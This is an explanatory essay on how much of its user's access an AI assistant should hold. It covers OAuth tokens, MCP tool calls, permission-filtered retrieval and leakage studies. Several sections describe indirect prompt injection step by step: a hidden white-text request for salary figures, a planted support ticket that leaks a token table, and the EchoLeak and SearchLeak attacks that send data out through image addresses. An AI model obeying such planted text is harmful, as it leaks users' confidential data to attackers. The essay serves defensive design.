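# Whether AI assistants should hold the same permissions as their users

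## How an AI assistant uses its user's permissions

An AI assistant uses a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, to retrieve a person's data and act on that person's behalf. It may search a mailbox, open files, check a calendar, fetch web pages and send messages. It needs permissions for nearly all of this, which are rights to perform a given operation (reading, sending, deleting) on a given resource (a message, a folder). These permissions usually come from the user, who connects her accounts to the assistant. The assistant then works with credentials that give it her own access.

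Whether an assistant should have all of its user's access is a new form of an old question in computer security. Programs have always run with somebody's authority, but an assistant is less predictable than a word processor because it works out its next step from whatever text it has just read. The range of steps it can take has also grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created for a single connection standard between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share built to take action.

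For example, an office worker named Dana might tell her assistant to answer a supplier's email asking whether a delivery due on Tuesday can come on Thursday instead. The assistant needs to read one email thread, perhaps check her calendar, and send one reply. But it can also access her whole mailbox and calendar, the web, and a folder of salary figures. A colleague once shared the folder with her for a budget round, and nobody has removed her access since.

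### From a request to an action

The assistant's application first receives Dana's sentence and adds it to the model's context, the text the model works from. The context also holds the manufacturer's standing instructions and a list of tools. Many products get that list through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Under the protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client inside the application requests the list from a server, a program that offers access to an outside system. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts.

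The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. The standard's example is a weather tool with "New York" as the location. For Dana, the first call might name a mail-search tool and give the supplier's name as the search term. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet, because the model has only produced text. The client sends the request to the server, the server runs the search, and the client puts the result into the model's context. Fetching material for the model before it answers is called retrieval. Some products also retrieve documents automatically, before the model has written anything.

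Most tasks take more than one tool call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as models that call tools in a loop until the task is done. In its example, a user wants a summary of what recent emails contain about an event, saved to a file. The model has to search the mail, retrieve messages and write to the disk. Dana's errand might take four calls: search for the supplier, open the message, read the calendar for Thursday and send the reply. Each result adds new text to the model's context, and the model chooses the next call based on it.

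Four parties take part in sending the reply. Dana wanted something done, the model chose the steps, the application held the credentials, and the mail service carried out the requests. As Surapani and colleagues point out, older access rules don't fit this arrangement well because they were developed for an authenticated user who asks for a particular thing directly. The mail service receives only a request and a credential, and has to decide from those whether to comply.

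### How a service decides whether to comply

The vocabulary for that decision comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. Dana is a principal in her company's systems, and a program or an organisation can be one too. People and principals need not match one to one. The paper describes a user who is accountable for valuable information and who, for unrelated work, identifies himself as a different principal that has no access to it, so that he cannot affect it by accident. The supplier, who is not a principal in the company's mail system, can send a message to Dana's inbox but cannot open anything there.

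Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that principal may carry out the requested action. Dana authenticates when she signs in with her password, but the service must separately determine whether she may read a given folder. Many services do this by keeping an access-control list for each object, which names the principals who may use it. Dana's name is still on the salary folder's list.

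To act for Dana, an assistant needs a credential to show the service, and the crude method is to use her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind most account connections today, lists the problems with giving passwords to other companies' applications. The application gets far more access than it needs. The user cannot limit it to some of her data or to a period of time, and she cannot revoke its access without also revoking access for every other application that uses the same password.

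OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents a limited grant of access. When Dana first connects her mail, the assistant's application sends her browser to an authorization server that the mail service trusts. She signs in there, so the application never handles her password, and she approves or refuses the access it requests. If she approves, the application receives a single-use code, which should expire within ten minutes, and exchanges it for the token. Hardt gives the example of a woman who lets a printing service fetch her photographs from a photo-sharing site in the same way.

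Each token has a scope, a list of the kinds of access it allows. The scope is written as words separated by spaces, and each word adds some access. The operator of the authorization server chooses the words, and the server may issue a narrower scope than the application requested. Dana's token might allow reading mail, sending mail, reading the calendar and reading files.

Under the Model Context Protocol, the client presents the token on the user's behalf when it makes a tool call, and a protected server accepts or refuses it. The server may also leave tools off its list if the token's scope does not cover them. Suppose the model calls a tool to open the salary folder. The file service confirms that the token is genuine, has not expired, represents Dana, and has a scope that includes reading files. It then finds her name on the folder's access-control list and opens the folder. All of these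 checks work as designed, but none of them tests whether the request has anything to do with a delivery.

Opinions differ on how well existing authorization methods suit AI assistants. Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the protocol's latest revision introduces no fundamentally new authorization concepts and that established OAuth practice remains highly applicable, even when one deployment involves several clients, servers and authorization servers. Surapani and colleagues argue that this practice leaves a gap, because an assistant may hold a valid token and still lack the user's authority for a particular action. The two positions conflict less than they first appear to. Tabata is writing about how systems issue and recognise tokens, where the old methods still work. OAuth deliberately does not specify what a token for Dana's assistant ought to allow.

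### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles for protection, two of which security engineers still cite often. One is least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege.

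Complete mediation is the rule that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. The system must reliably identify where each request comes from, and its designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. If the personnel office removes Dana's access to the salary folder at noon, a request from Dana one minute later should fail, even though the same request succeeded at eleven. The Model Context Protocol contains a small example of the rule. A shopping tool may give the model a reference number for a basket, which the model includes in later calls. If the server authenticates its callers, knowing the number doesn't entitle anyone to the basket, and the server should check the caller's authorization each time.

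Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and for an assistant, complete mediation is easier to follow than least privilege. Complete mediation requires a check at every call, which a service can perform without knowing why the call was made. It would not have kept the assistant out of the salary folder, because Dana has permission to open it. Least privilege would have, but only if someone could specify what the assistant's job was. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is simpler for a phone app, because the developer knows what the app is for and declares its permissions when the user installs it, and an analyst can compare the declaration with the code. An assistant has no such fixed purpose, because its job changes with each request from the user.

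### Instructions hidden in the data

The supplier cannot open Dana's files, but he can write text that her assistant will read. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an assistant retrieves, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and was the first to analyze it systematically. Earlier work on manipulating language models had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper observed that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. Dana's request and the supplier's message, for example, end up in the same context, and both are written in ordinary language.

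An attacker can deliver such text by putting it on a web page for a search to turn up, emailing it to the victim, or tricking a user into copying it from a website and pasting it into the assistant. The planted text can also be short and direct the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on Bing's GPT-4-based chat service, code-completion tools, and applications they had built for the purpose. When the chat service was open in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, text on a page that was invisible to human readers was enough to affect the model. Their evidence consisted of qualitative demonstrations, and they described an assistant that reads mail, looks up personal data and sends it out only as a possible scenario. Real attacks on systems that use tools soon followed. Christodorescu and colleagues collect eleven case studies, including one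 in which data leaked out through Microsoft Copilot.

In Dana's case, the supplier's message might contain a request to find the latest salary figures and include them in the reply, written in white text on a white background below the question about Thursday. If the model complies, it writes a call to read the folder and then a call to send a message. Both calls pass because they carry Dana's valid token. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that somebody with less authority leads into misusing the authority it holds for someone else.

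A rule that the model must ignore all instructions in retrieved text would block some requests that the user wants carried out. The visible part of the supplier's email is a request to confirm a date, and Dana wants the assistant to act on it. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about tool descriptions, which come from outside but which the model must follow to use the tools. They distinguish a welcome adjustment of the task from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes what the assistant does.

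### Four answers

Designers have four main options for the permissions of an assistant like Dana's. They differ in whose identity the assistant uses, how much it can access, and how long that access lasts.

One arrangement is a shared service account, through which the assistant serves everyone in the company. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protection group" for a principal that several people may use, and Hardt specifies a type of grant that lets an application obtain a token on its own behalf rather than a particular user's. When the assistant works for Dana, its access depends on the permissions an administrator gave the account. These may cover the mailbox for deliveries and the company calendar. They may exclude the salary folder, which Dana could open herself, or include contracts that she could not. If the services record only the account that made each request, their logs will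 not show whether the assistant was acting for Dana or a colleague.

A second option is to give the assistant the user's full permissions. The token represents Dana and has the widest scope the services offer, so the assistant can open anything she can. This includes the supplier's thread and every other message she has kept, the calendar, and the salary folder as long as she stays on the list. The assistant can also send mail as Dana to any address she could write to. When she gains or loses access to something, so does the assistant, without anyone changing a setting.

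The company can instead register the assistant as a principal of its own, which acts for Dana but holds only a subset of her permissions. Dana or an administrator chooses the subset beforehand. It might let the assistant read and send mail and read the calendar, but not open shared folders. The assistant then can't open the salary figures, although Dana still can, and the services can record that the assistant made a request on her behalf. The subset stays the same from one errand to the next, so on the day of the supplier's email the assistant can still read all her other correspondence.

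The remaining option is to set permissions for each task, based on what Dana has just asked for, and end them when the work is finished. Here they would cover reading the supplier's thread, looking at the calendar for the week of the delivery, and sending one reply to the supplier's address. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user tells a browser assistant to post a comment saying that the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The assistant may go to that issue and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else on the site or in the user's browser session. These permissions depend on the user's request, so nobody could have listed them in advance, and her next request may call for different ones. If Dana then asks what the supplier charged for the last three deliveries, the assistant needs to read invoices that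 the first task did not require.

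## The user's permissions as an upper limit

The main argument for matching an assistant's permissions to its user's is that nobody gains access they lacked. Suppose Dana uses an assistant in her company's systems. With its help, she can do anything that either of them is permitted to do. If the assistant has only permissions that Dana also has, she could already do all of it herself, including opening anything the assistant finds for her.

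The company also keeps its existing access rules. Its personnel office has decided who may read pay records, project leads have decided who may edit their plans, and an administrator updates the groups when somebody changes department. An assistant with Dana's permissions inherits all of these decisions, so nobody has to write a second set of rules, which would eventually conflict with the first.

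Matching is also the most useful arrangement for Dana, because the assistant can do whatever she is entitled to ask for. If it had less access, she would sometimes be refused a file that she can open with two clicks. She would then probably paste the file's contents into the conversation, and the assistant would have the text anyway.

### What a shared service account adds

The first part of this argument fails if the assistant runs under a shared service account with permissions S. Anyone who can query the assistant can then reach everything in P or S. For the assistant to serve every employee as well as that employee's own permissions would, S has to include everything that any of them may read. A new trainee can then use the assistant to see whatever the finance director can see. *Agentic RAG architecture*, a page by the identity-management company Okta, describes the same effect when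 several agents in a workflow run under one service account, since each agent holds the union of all their permissions. Okta sells products that address this problem, but the point follows from basic set theory.

The company could tell the model to withhold anything the user isn't allowed to see. The model would then have the restricted text and would have to decide from the wording of a conversation whether to reveal it. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues instead that authorization should stay deterministic and outside the language model. A trainee who gets a refusal from the model can rephrase the question, but rephrasing a request doesn't change which files a server lets the trainee open.

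A 2025 demonstration by the security company General Analysis shows a related fault. The company built a support-ticket system with invented data on Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Supabase developers can use row-level security, which attaches rules to a table and applies them to each query, so that customers can retrieve only their own rows. The researchers connected the coding assistant Cursor to the database through the Model Context Protocol, using the "service role", an administrative credential exempt from row-level security. Posing as a customer, they filed a ticket that contained instructions for the assistant. When a developer asked the assistant for the latest open tickets, it read those instructions and copied the contents of a private table of access tokens into the ticket, where the customer could read them.

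The permission fault here was that the assistant's credential was exempt from the database rules that kept customers away from the token table. Unlike the curious trainee, the developer using the assistant could legitimately hold administrative access, so an assistant with exactly his permissions could have leaked the same table. A credential limited to the ticket tables would have prevented the leak. The case is therefore evidence against running assistants on administrative credentials, but it does not support the idea that matching the user's permissions is enough.

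When an assistant seems to need more access than its user has, giving the user a limited permission can be enough. If Dana wants to meet a colleague whose calendar she cannot read, the calendar service can let her see when the colleague is busy without showing why, and her assistant can use the same permission. Similarly, if the company decides that Dana may know an average salary, the personnel system could calculate it for her. The company would not have to give her assistant the underlying records and hope that it passes on only the average.

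### How permission-filtered retrieval works

Keeping the assistant within Dana's permissions is simple when it opens a file through the file service, which checks the access-control list. It is harder when the assistant searches across a company's documents, because a search needs an index. The index is a copy of the documents, built by a program that had to read all of them, and the original access checks do not protect that copy unless somebody applies them to the index too.

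That work starts at indexing. As Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the system splits documents into passages called chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For permission filtering, the indexing program also labels each chunk with the people or groups on the document's access-control list. Every chunk from the salary folder would be labeled with the personnel group and Dana's name.

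When Dana asks a question, the application should take her identity from the sign-in and pass it directly to the retrieval system. If the model supplied the identity in its tool call, a planted sentence in an email could cause it to supply someone else's. The retrieval system then looks up the groups Dana belongs to. Mu and colleagues consider an identity check before retrieval insufficient on its own.

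Next the system compares those identities with the labels. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide for an open-source authorization system, describes two ways to do this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from retrieved documents. The system can search for candidate documents and then check whether the user may view each one. Alternatively, it can request the full list of documents the user may read once and keep only the candidates on that list. A third possibility is to include the permission condition in the search, so that it ranks only chunks the user may read.

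In the last step, the system builds the context by ranking the remaining chunks and giving the model the best few along with Dana's question. Once the text is in the context, no access-control list governs it. The model may quote it, summarise it or combine it with something else, so the filtering has to be complete before this step. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), the assistant can reach the document store only through a gate, which enforces a policy written by an accountable authority. The gate never reads the text of the request, so persuasive wording cannot influence it.

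Databases need finer checks than documents do. If Dana asks what the company paid a supplier called Norton last year, the system has to work out which Norton she means and whether she may see that supplier, that part of the accounts, and each field in the record. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends making these checks outside the model and before the query runs. If there are several matches, the system should check Dana's permissions before the assistant shows her the options, because a question such as "Do you mean Norton Freight or the Norton acquisition?" could itself reveal a confidential deal.

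### Filtering before or after the search

Designers disagree most about where to put the filter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three arrangements, using the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471 because it is in her queue but may not see claim 4472. Metadata filtering stores access labels with each chunk and applies them during the search. Namespace separation puts each group's documents in a separate collection, which gives the strongest isolation but multiplies storage and complexity. Post-retrieval filtering searches everything and then discards what the officer may not see. The book rates this the easiest to build but the weakest, because the forbidden chunk has already been retrieved and only one filter keeps it from the model.

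The best-known measurement seems to confirm this by a wide margin, but it combines figures from three papers that tested different systems and counted different things. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, reports that fetching data first and checking permissions afterwards exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries. It also reports that enforcing the rules inside the database engine eliminates leakage between tenants, the separate customers whose data share one system.

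The 86.1% comes from Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026). According to the survey's appendix, it is a structural leak rate, which counts unauthorized chunks that the search retrieved. A later filter could still have removed them. The rate at which restricted keywords appeared in answers was lower but still serious, at 41.3% and 29.5% in the two results the appendix lists. A filter that removed every forbidden chunk before the model answered would have kept that text out, so either restricted text reached the model in the systems tested, or the keyword match also caught words from permitted sources. All of these rates fell to zero under authorization-first retrieval, which Namboothiri defines in a separate overview of the field as checking authorization before deciding which passages the search may consider.

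One of the results of zero leaks with database rules comes from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which compared two designs for a retrieval service. The first combined a specialised vector database, PostgreSQL and a cache, and filtered by tenant in application code. A bug in the filter made it leak on two of 1,000 queries (0.2%). The second kept everything in PostgreSQL, filtered in the database engine, and leaked on none. Zero leaks in 1,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so the counts alone don't show which design leaks less. The better argument for filtering in the engine is that it applies the rule even when a programmer forgets to, unless the connection is exempt, as Supabase's service role was.

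The other leak rate of zero comes from *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026). In its test, one tenant sent probes for another tenant's data, and a probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one unauthorized chunk. The paper reports that 98–100% of probes leaked without a permission check, although Liu and colleagues list the starting rate as 80%. With the check, none leaked, even when the filter ran after the search. The survey's contrast between early and late filtering would not suggest that last result.

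*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found the same in an assistant's stored memories. Search without a permission filter put forbidden items into 82,266 of 100,000 contexts. Filtering before ranking put none into 200,000 contexts. Other methods, including filtering after the search, put none into another 180,000.

| Test | What counts as a leak | No permission filter | Late or application-level filter | Filter in the search or database |
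|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namboothiri, as reported by Liu and colleagues | Query that retrieves unauthorized chunks | – | 86.1%, counted at retrieval | 0% |
| Budigi and Sirigiri | Query that returns another tenant's data | – | 0.2%, from a bug | 0% |
| Arceo and Narsing | Probe that returns another tenant's chunk | 98–100% | 0% | 0% |
| *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* | Context that contains a forbidden item | 82% | 0% | 0% |

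The 86.1% is close to the rates that the other tests found with no filter, which makes sense if it mainly measures how often forbidden documents rank near the top of an ordinary search. The figure is a good reason to have a filter, but it cannot show that a working filter fails because it comes late.

Late filtering can also leave the user with nothing. Suppose a search returns its 20 best matches and Dana may read 2% of the company's documents. If permission and relevance are unrelated, she will receive an average of 0.4 documents. Arceo and Narsing measured this effect with Recall@5, the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first five results. With late filtering, it fell from 1.000 in a collection of 100 chunks to 0.002 in one of 50,000. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* found no such loss, but its tests included only eight distracting items, too few to fill the 20 places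 in the search window. It also found that filtering before ranking raised Recall@5 by 0.298 compared with no filter, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

The system can compensate by fetching many more candidates, but Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) point out in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* that most of the effort then goes into documents the user cannot open. Building one index for each role avoids this waste, but if ten roles share a document, the system stores its vectors ten times. Han and colleagues favour combining separate partitions, for queries permitted to search only a small part of the data, with a shared filtered index for broad queries.

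A late filter can also leak information about the documents it hides. Many search engines score a word partly by how rare it is across the whole collection. If that calculation includes hidden documents, the scores of visible ones shift slightly when a hidden document contains the word. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) reports that filtering after the query can fail to isolate users when the system accepts rich queries, and that separate indexes fix this but require more resources. An attacker would need to choose queries carefully and study the results closely, so this matters more for a database shared by rival firms than for Dana's office.

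### Out-of-date indexes and wrong labels

Early filtering depends on labels copied into the index, and these copies go out of date. If Dana loses access to the salary folder at noon and the index updates at midnight, search will keep showing her the salaries for twelve hours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls metadata filtering brittle because a change of permission touches every chunk. A folder of 300 documents with 40 chunks each has 12,000 labels to rewrite. Labelling chunks with groups instead of individuals reduces the work, because a person can then leave a group without any change to the index.

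Keeping permissions and vectors in different systems adds ways for them to disagree. Budigi and Sirigiri counted seven ways synchronization could fail in their design with separate services. That design saved each change in two operations and needed about 1,800 lines of code to keep the parts synchronized. The single-database design needed about 120 lines and saved the document and its permissions together, so one could not change without the other.

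A final check against the source's current access list closes most of the remaining gap. The system first uses the labels to narrow the search, then checks with the file service whether Dana may still open each of the few remaining documents. This applies complete mediation to search results, and the late filter is useful here as a second barrier. The insurance system in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines these methods by filtering on metadata first, filtering again after retrieval, and keeping the most restricted class in separate collections.

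Deletion can leave traces too. Liu and colleagues describe work by Chakraborttii and others on vectors that a system has marked as deleted but not physically removed. An attacker with direct access to the index could partly reconstruct the text until somebody rebuilt the index. Dana could not do this through the assistant's search box, but an intruder or a careless contractor might.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. Liu and colleagues report that some defences that combine text search with a graph of related documents became vulnerable again when 5–10% of the labels were randomly corrupted. They note that claims of zero leakage almost always depend on fragile assumptions, such as perfectly clean permission data. A missing label is easier to handle than a wrong one. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it,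 so an unlabelled chunk should stay out of every user's results until somebody labels it.

Some designers have tried letting a language model judge permissions where labels are poor. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter on invented roles and reported 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of the filter's positive decisions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) According to Liu and colleagues, a simple static filter scored 0.93–0.94 on the same 389 queries. *ARBITER* acknowledges a performance gap to close before the system is ready for use. An error in about one decision in seven might be tolerable in product recommendations but would be hard to accept in controlling access to salary records.

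### Microsoft's rule and the problem of oversharing

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's mail, documents and meetings, shows users only organisational data that they have at least permission to view, according to Microsoft's data, privacy and security documentation. It uses the same access controls as Microsoft's other office services, and the same limits apply to its search index. For some encrypted documents, the user needs the right to extract content as well as the right to view it, so Copilot may be unable to summarise a file that the user can read. Attackers can still try to manipulate the assistant within the limits of the user's permissions, as researchers did in the EchoLeak attack.

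The documentation also tells customers to use the permission settings in services such as SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, so that the right people have access to the right content. This is a substantial condition, because companies' permissions are often wider than anyone intended, a problem known as oversharing. Somebody creates a link that works for the whole company because it is quicker than naming six colleagues. A folder inherits the settings of the site above it. A project ends and its members keep their access, as Dana kept hers to the salary folder after the budget round.

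Such mistakes may do little harm for years, because a person has to know that a file exists and go looking for it. Dana has probably forgotten that she can open the salary folder. Ordinary search already weakened this accidental protection, and an assistant weakens it further because it searches by meaning, so Dana doesn't need the name of the file or the words inside it. If she asks what a new driver would cost the delivery team, the assistant might answer with a named colleague's salary. She may not notice where the number came from before she pastes it into a message to someone who has no right to see it.

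None of the leakage tests would count this as a failure, because they count a leak only when the system retrieves something that the user lacks permission to read, and Dana has permission. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about licensed databases, where zero unauthorized retrieval does not show what an authorized subscriber may do with the text. Only 16 of their 118 papers consider an authorized user as the possible attacker. A company could reproduce the best result in the table and still have an assistant that reveals employees' salaries to their coworkers.

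Correcting the permissions would fix the problem for people and assistants alike, and a defender of matching can fairly say that the assistant has only exposed an existing mistake. But the correction is slow. Somebody has to review years of shared folders and decide who needs each one, and perhaps only the documents' owners know. In the meantime, administrators can use a Microsoft setting called Restricted SharePoint Search, which limits company-wide search and Copilot to a chosen list of sites, along with files that users own, have recently opened or have received directly from others. The setting leaves employees' permissions unchanged but gives the assistant less to search than those employees could open by hand.

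Dana's permissions are therefore a sound maximum for her assistant, because anything beyond them would give her access that nobody had granted. That does not mean the assistant should have all of her access. Her permissions come from every job she has been given and every folder anyone has shared with her, and today she has asked only about a delivery.

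## Why the same permissions carry more risk in an assistant's hands

When Dana's company let her open the salary folder, it relied on her judgment as well as an access-control list. Dana knows that salaries are confidential, and she would wonder why a supplier wanted to see them. Her assistant can hold the same permission, pass the same checks, and use it in a way she never would. Engineers encountered an early form of this problem in the 1970s, in a program far simpler than a language model.

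### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, tells a story that he describes as nearly true. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file, in a system directory called SYSX, of which language features people used. To let it update that file, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler permission to write to any file in the directory.

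The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer who had no permission to write to the billing file learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. Writing output to whatever file the user named was correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might have wanted it there. A list of forbidden names would have needed a new entry for every sensitive file. Tymshare's rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down joined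 its conditions with fourteen "ands" and "ors".

He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the customer's permission for the debugging output, but its requests could not specify which permission to use. Security engineers now call this ambient authority, meaning authority that applies to whatever a program names, without the request specifying on whose behalf the program is using it. The compiler supplied a file name, and the operating system approved it based on all the permissions the compiler held.

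Tymshare first added a command that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using. A request for the billing file under the customer's authority would then have failed. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system controlled access to other things besides files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify an object and carry the permission to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he could not have given it one for the billing file because he had none.

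### From the compiler to the assistant

With only the customer's authority, Tymshare's compiler could not have touched the billing file. Limiting an assistant to Dana's access, instead of running it on a shared service account, avoids the same mistake. But matching an assistant's permissions to its user's may not fully solve the problem Hardy described.

Unlike the compiler, which took directions from one customer at a time, Dana's assistant has both her request and the supplier's email in its context. If the model calls a tool to open a folder, the call carries Dana's token but doesn't record whether her request or the supplier's email prompted it. This is ambient authority again, with the supplier in place of the dishonest customer and Dana's permissions in place of the compiler's.

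The argument against giving the assistant all of Dana's access has three premises: the assistant reads text written by strangers, it cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and it can act with her authority. If all three are true, a stranger can sometimes direct how the assistant uses that authority.

Text from strangers is hard to keep out, because it arrives in ordinary emails and web pages. The company could limit the assistant to documents written by its own staff, but then the assistant could not answer the supplier.

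The disputed claim is the one about instructions and data, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a firm position on it in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection. Many websites build database commands in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written site may paste a visitor's words straight into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a form can then make the database execute it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's words separately, so the database never treats the words as part of the command.

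A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train the model to prioritize its user's instructions, mark outside text as data, or run a detector over it. David C considers these methods useful but says they add a distinction that the technology does not inherently make. A filter for suspicious phrases is especially weak because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

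His inference from how models work to what they can never do is questionable. People also read orders and information with the same eyes, and most learn not to obey a letter just because it contains a command. Training could make models very reliable at this without any built-in separation between orders and information. But the argument about permissions requires only that models sometimes fail and that nobody can tell beforehand which text will make them fail.

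The assistant's authority then determines how much damage a failure can do. David C equates the impact with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. He therefore advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do and, if the remaining risk is too high, to consider whether a language model suits the job. Authority is also the easiest of the three premises for Dana's company to change, since it can decide today what the token allows.

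### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Two attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product that follows the matching rule, illustrate the argument. The earlier one, EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* from the disclosure by Aim Security, the company that discovered it.

Copilot could read the employee's mail and the files the employee could open. The attacker, who had no account at the company and could not ask Copilot questions, only had to send the employee an email with hidden instructions and wait. When the employee asked a question that caused Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details in the address of an image. The image loaded automatically on the employee's screen, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

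Several defences failed. Microsoft's detector for injected instructions missed the email because it read like a normal request to a human recipient. A filter for outside links did not catch one way of writing them, and a browser rule that blocked images from unapproved sites allowed a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch outside addresses. Aim Security reported the attack in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip such links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reported options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

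The file permissions worked as intended. Copilot read only documents that the employee was entitled to read, so permission-filtered retrieval would have let them all through. Reddy and Gujral call the attack a privilege escalation, which is accurate from the attacker's side, because he started out able to send an email and ended up using the employee's read access.

SearchLeak, or CVE-2026-42824, followed about a year later. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains how researchers at the security company Varonis built a link to Microsoft's website with instructions in the part of the address that normally holds a search query. When an employee clicked it, Copilot treated the query as a request, searched the mailbox, and put what it found into an image address. The page began loading the image before Microsoft's clean-up step had run, and Bing, which was on the list of approved sites, used the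 address to request the image from the attacker's server.

According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the attack could reach whatever the signed-in employee had permission to access, including mail, calendar entries, and indexed files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service. Taler says such files might contain employees' salaries, for example. The prompt he published took only the title of an email, so the wider reach is an inference from Copilot's permissions. But one title can be enough to let an attacker into accounts on other services, where Copilot has no permissions, because sign-in codes often appear in subject lines and may stay valid for several minutes.

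Here too Copilot searched only material the employee could already open. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the fault as critical, with a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, and records that the company had fully mitigated it without any action by customers and knew of no exploitation.

EchoLeak's instructions came in an email, which the model should have treated as data, while SearchLeak's arrived in the place reserved for the user's request. A model that ignored every command in retrieved text would still have carried out SearchLeak's instructions, because nothing in its context showed that the employee hadn't typed them.

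Researchers found both faults, and neither has a known victim, so the cases show that such attacks are possible but not how common they are. A defender of matching permissions could also blame the attacks on ordinary web faults, which Microsoft has since repaired. Each attack did need a way to get the data out. But a year after Microsoft closed the route EchoLeak used, SearchLeak used much the same one, through a trusted Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address. Neither repair reduced what Copilot could read. The Next Web suggests that companies tighten access so that Copilot indexes less, which would reduce what undiscovered faults could expose.

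### Attackers deceive people too

A message that appears to come from the finance director might persuade Dana to send the salary figures herself. Her company knows this and still lets her keep her access, so denying her assistant the same access because of that risk can look inconsistent.

One reason to treat assistants and users differently is that assistants act faster. Dana would need a few minutes to find and attach the file, and in that time she might have second thoughts or mention the odd request to a colleague. In SearchLeak, the data left while Copilot was still writing its answer.

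Scale matters more, because copies of one model share their weaknesses, so text that works against one assistant has a good chance of working against many. People differ in what they know and notice, and an email that fools Dana may not fool the person at the next desk. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral. Uniformity also helps the defence, since Microsoft could repair each fault for every customer at once, which no company can do with its staff.

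It is harder to say whether people or assistants have better judgement. A model might spot a forged address that a tired employee overlooks. But Dana knows things about her workplace that nobody has written down, for example that this supplier has never asked about pay and that the finance director always phones about anything sensitive. She also can't see instructions hidden in white text on a white background, so she can't obey them. A fair comparison would expose people and assistants to the same attacks, give them the same access, and count the leaks from each.

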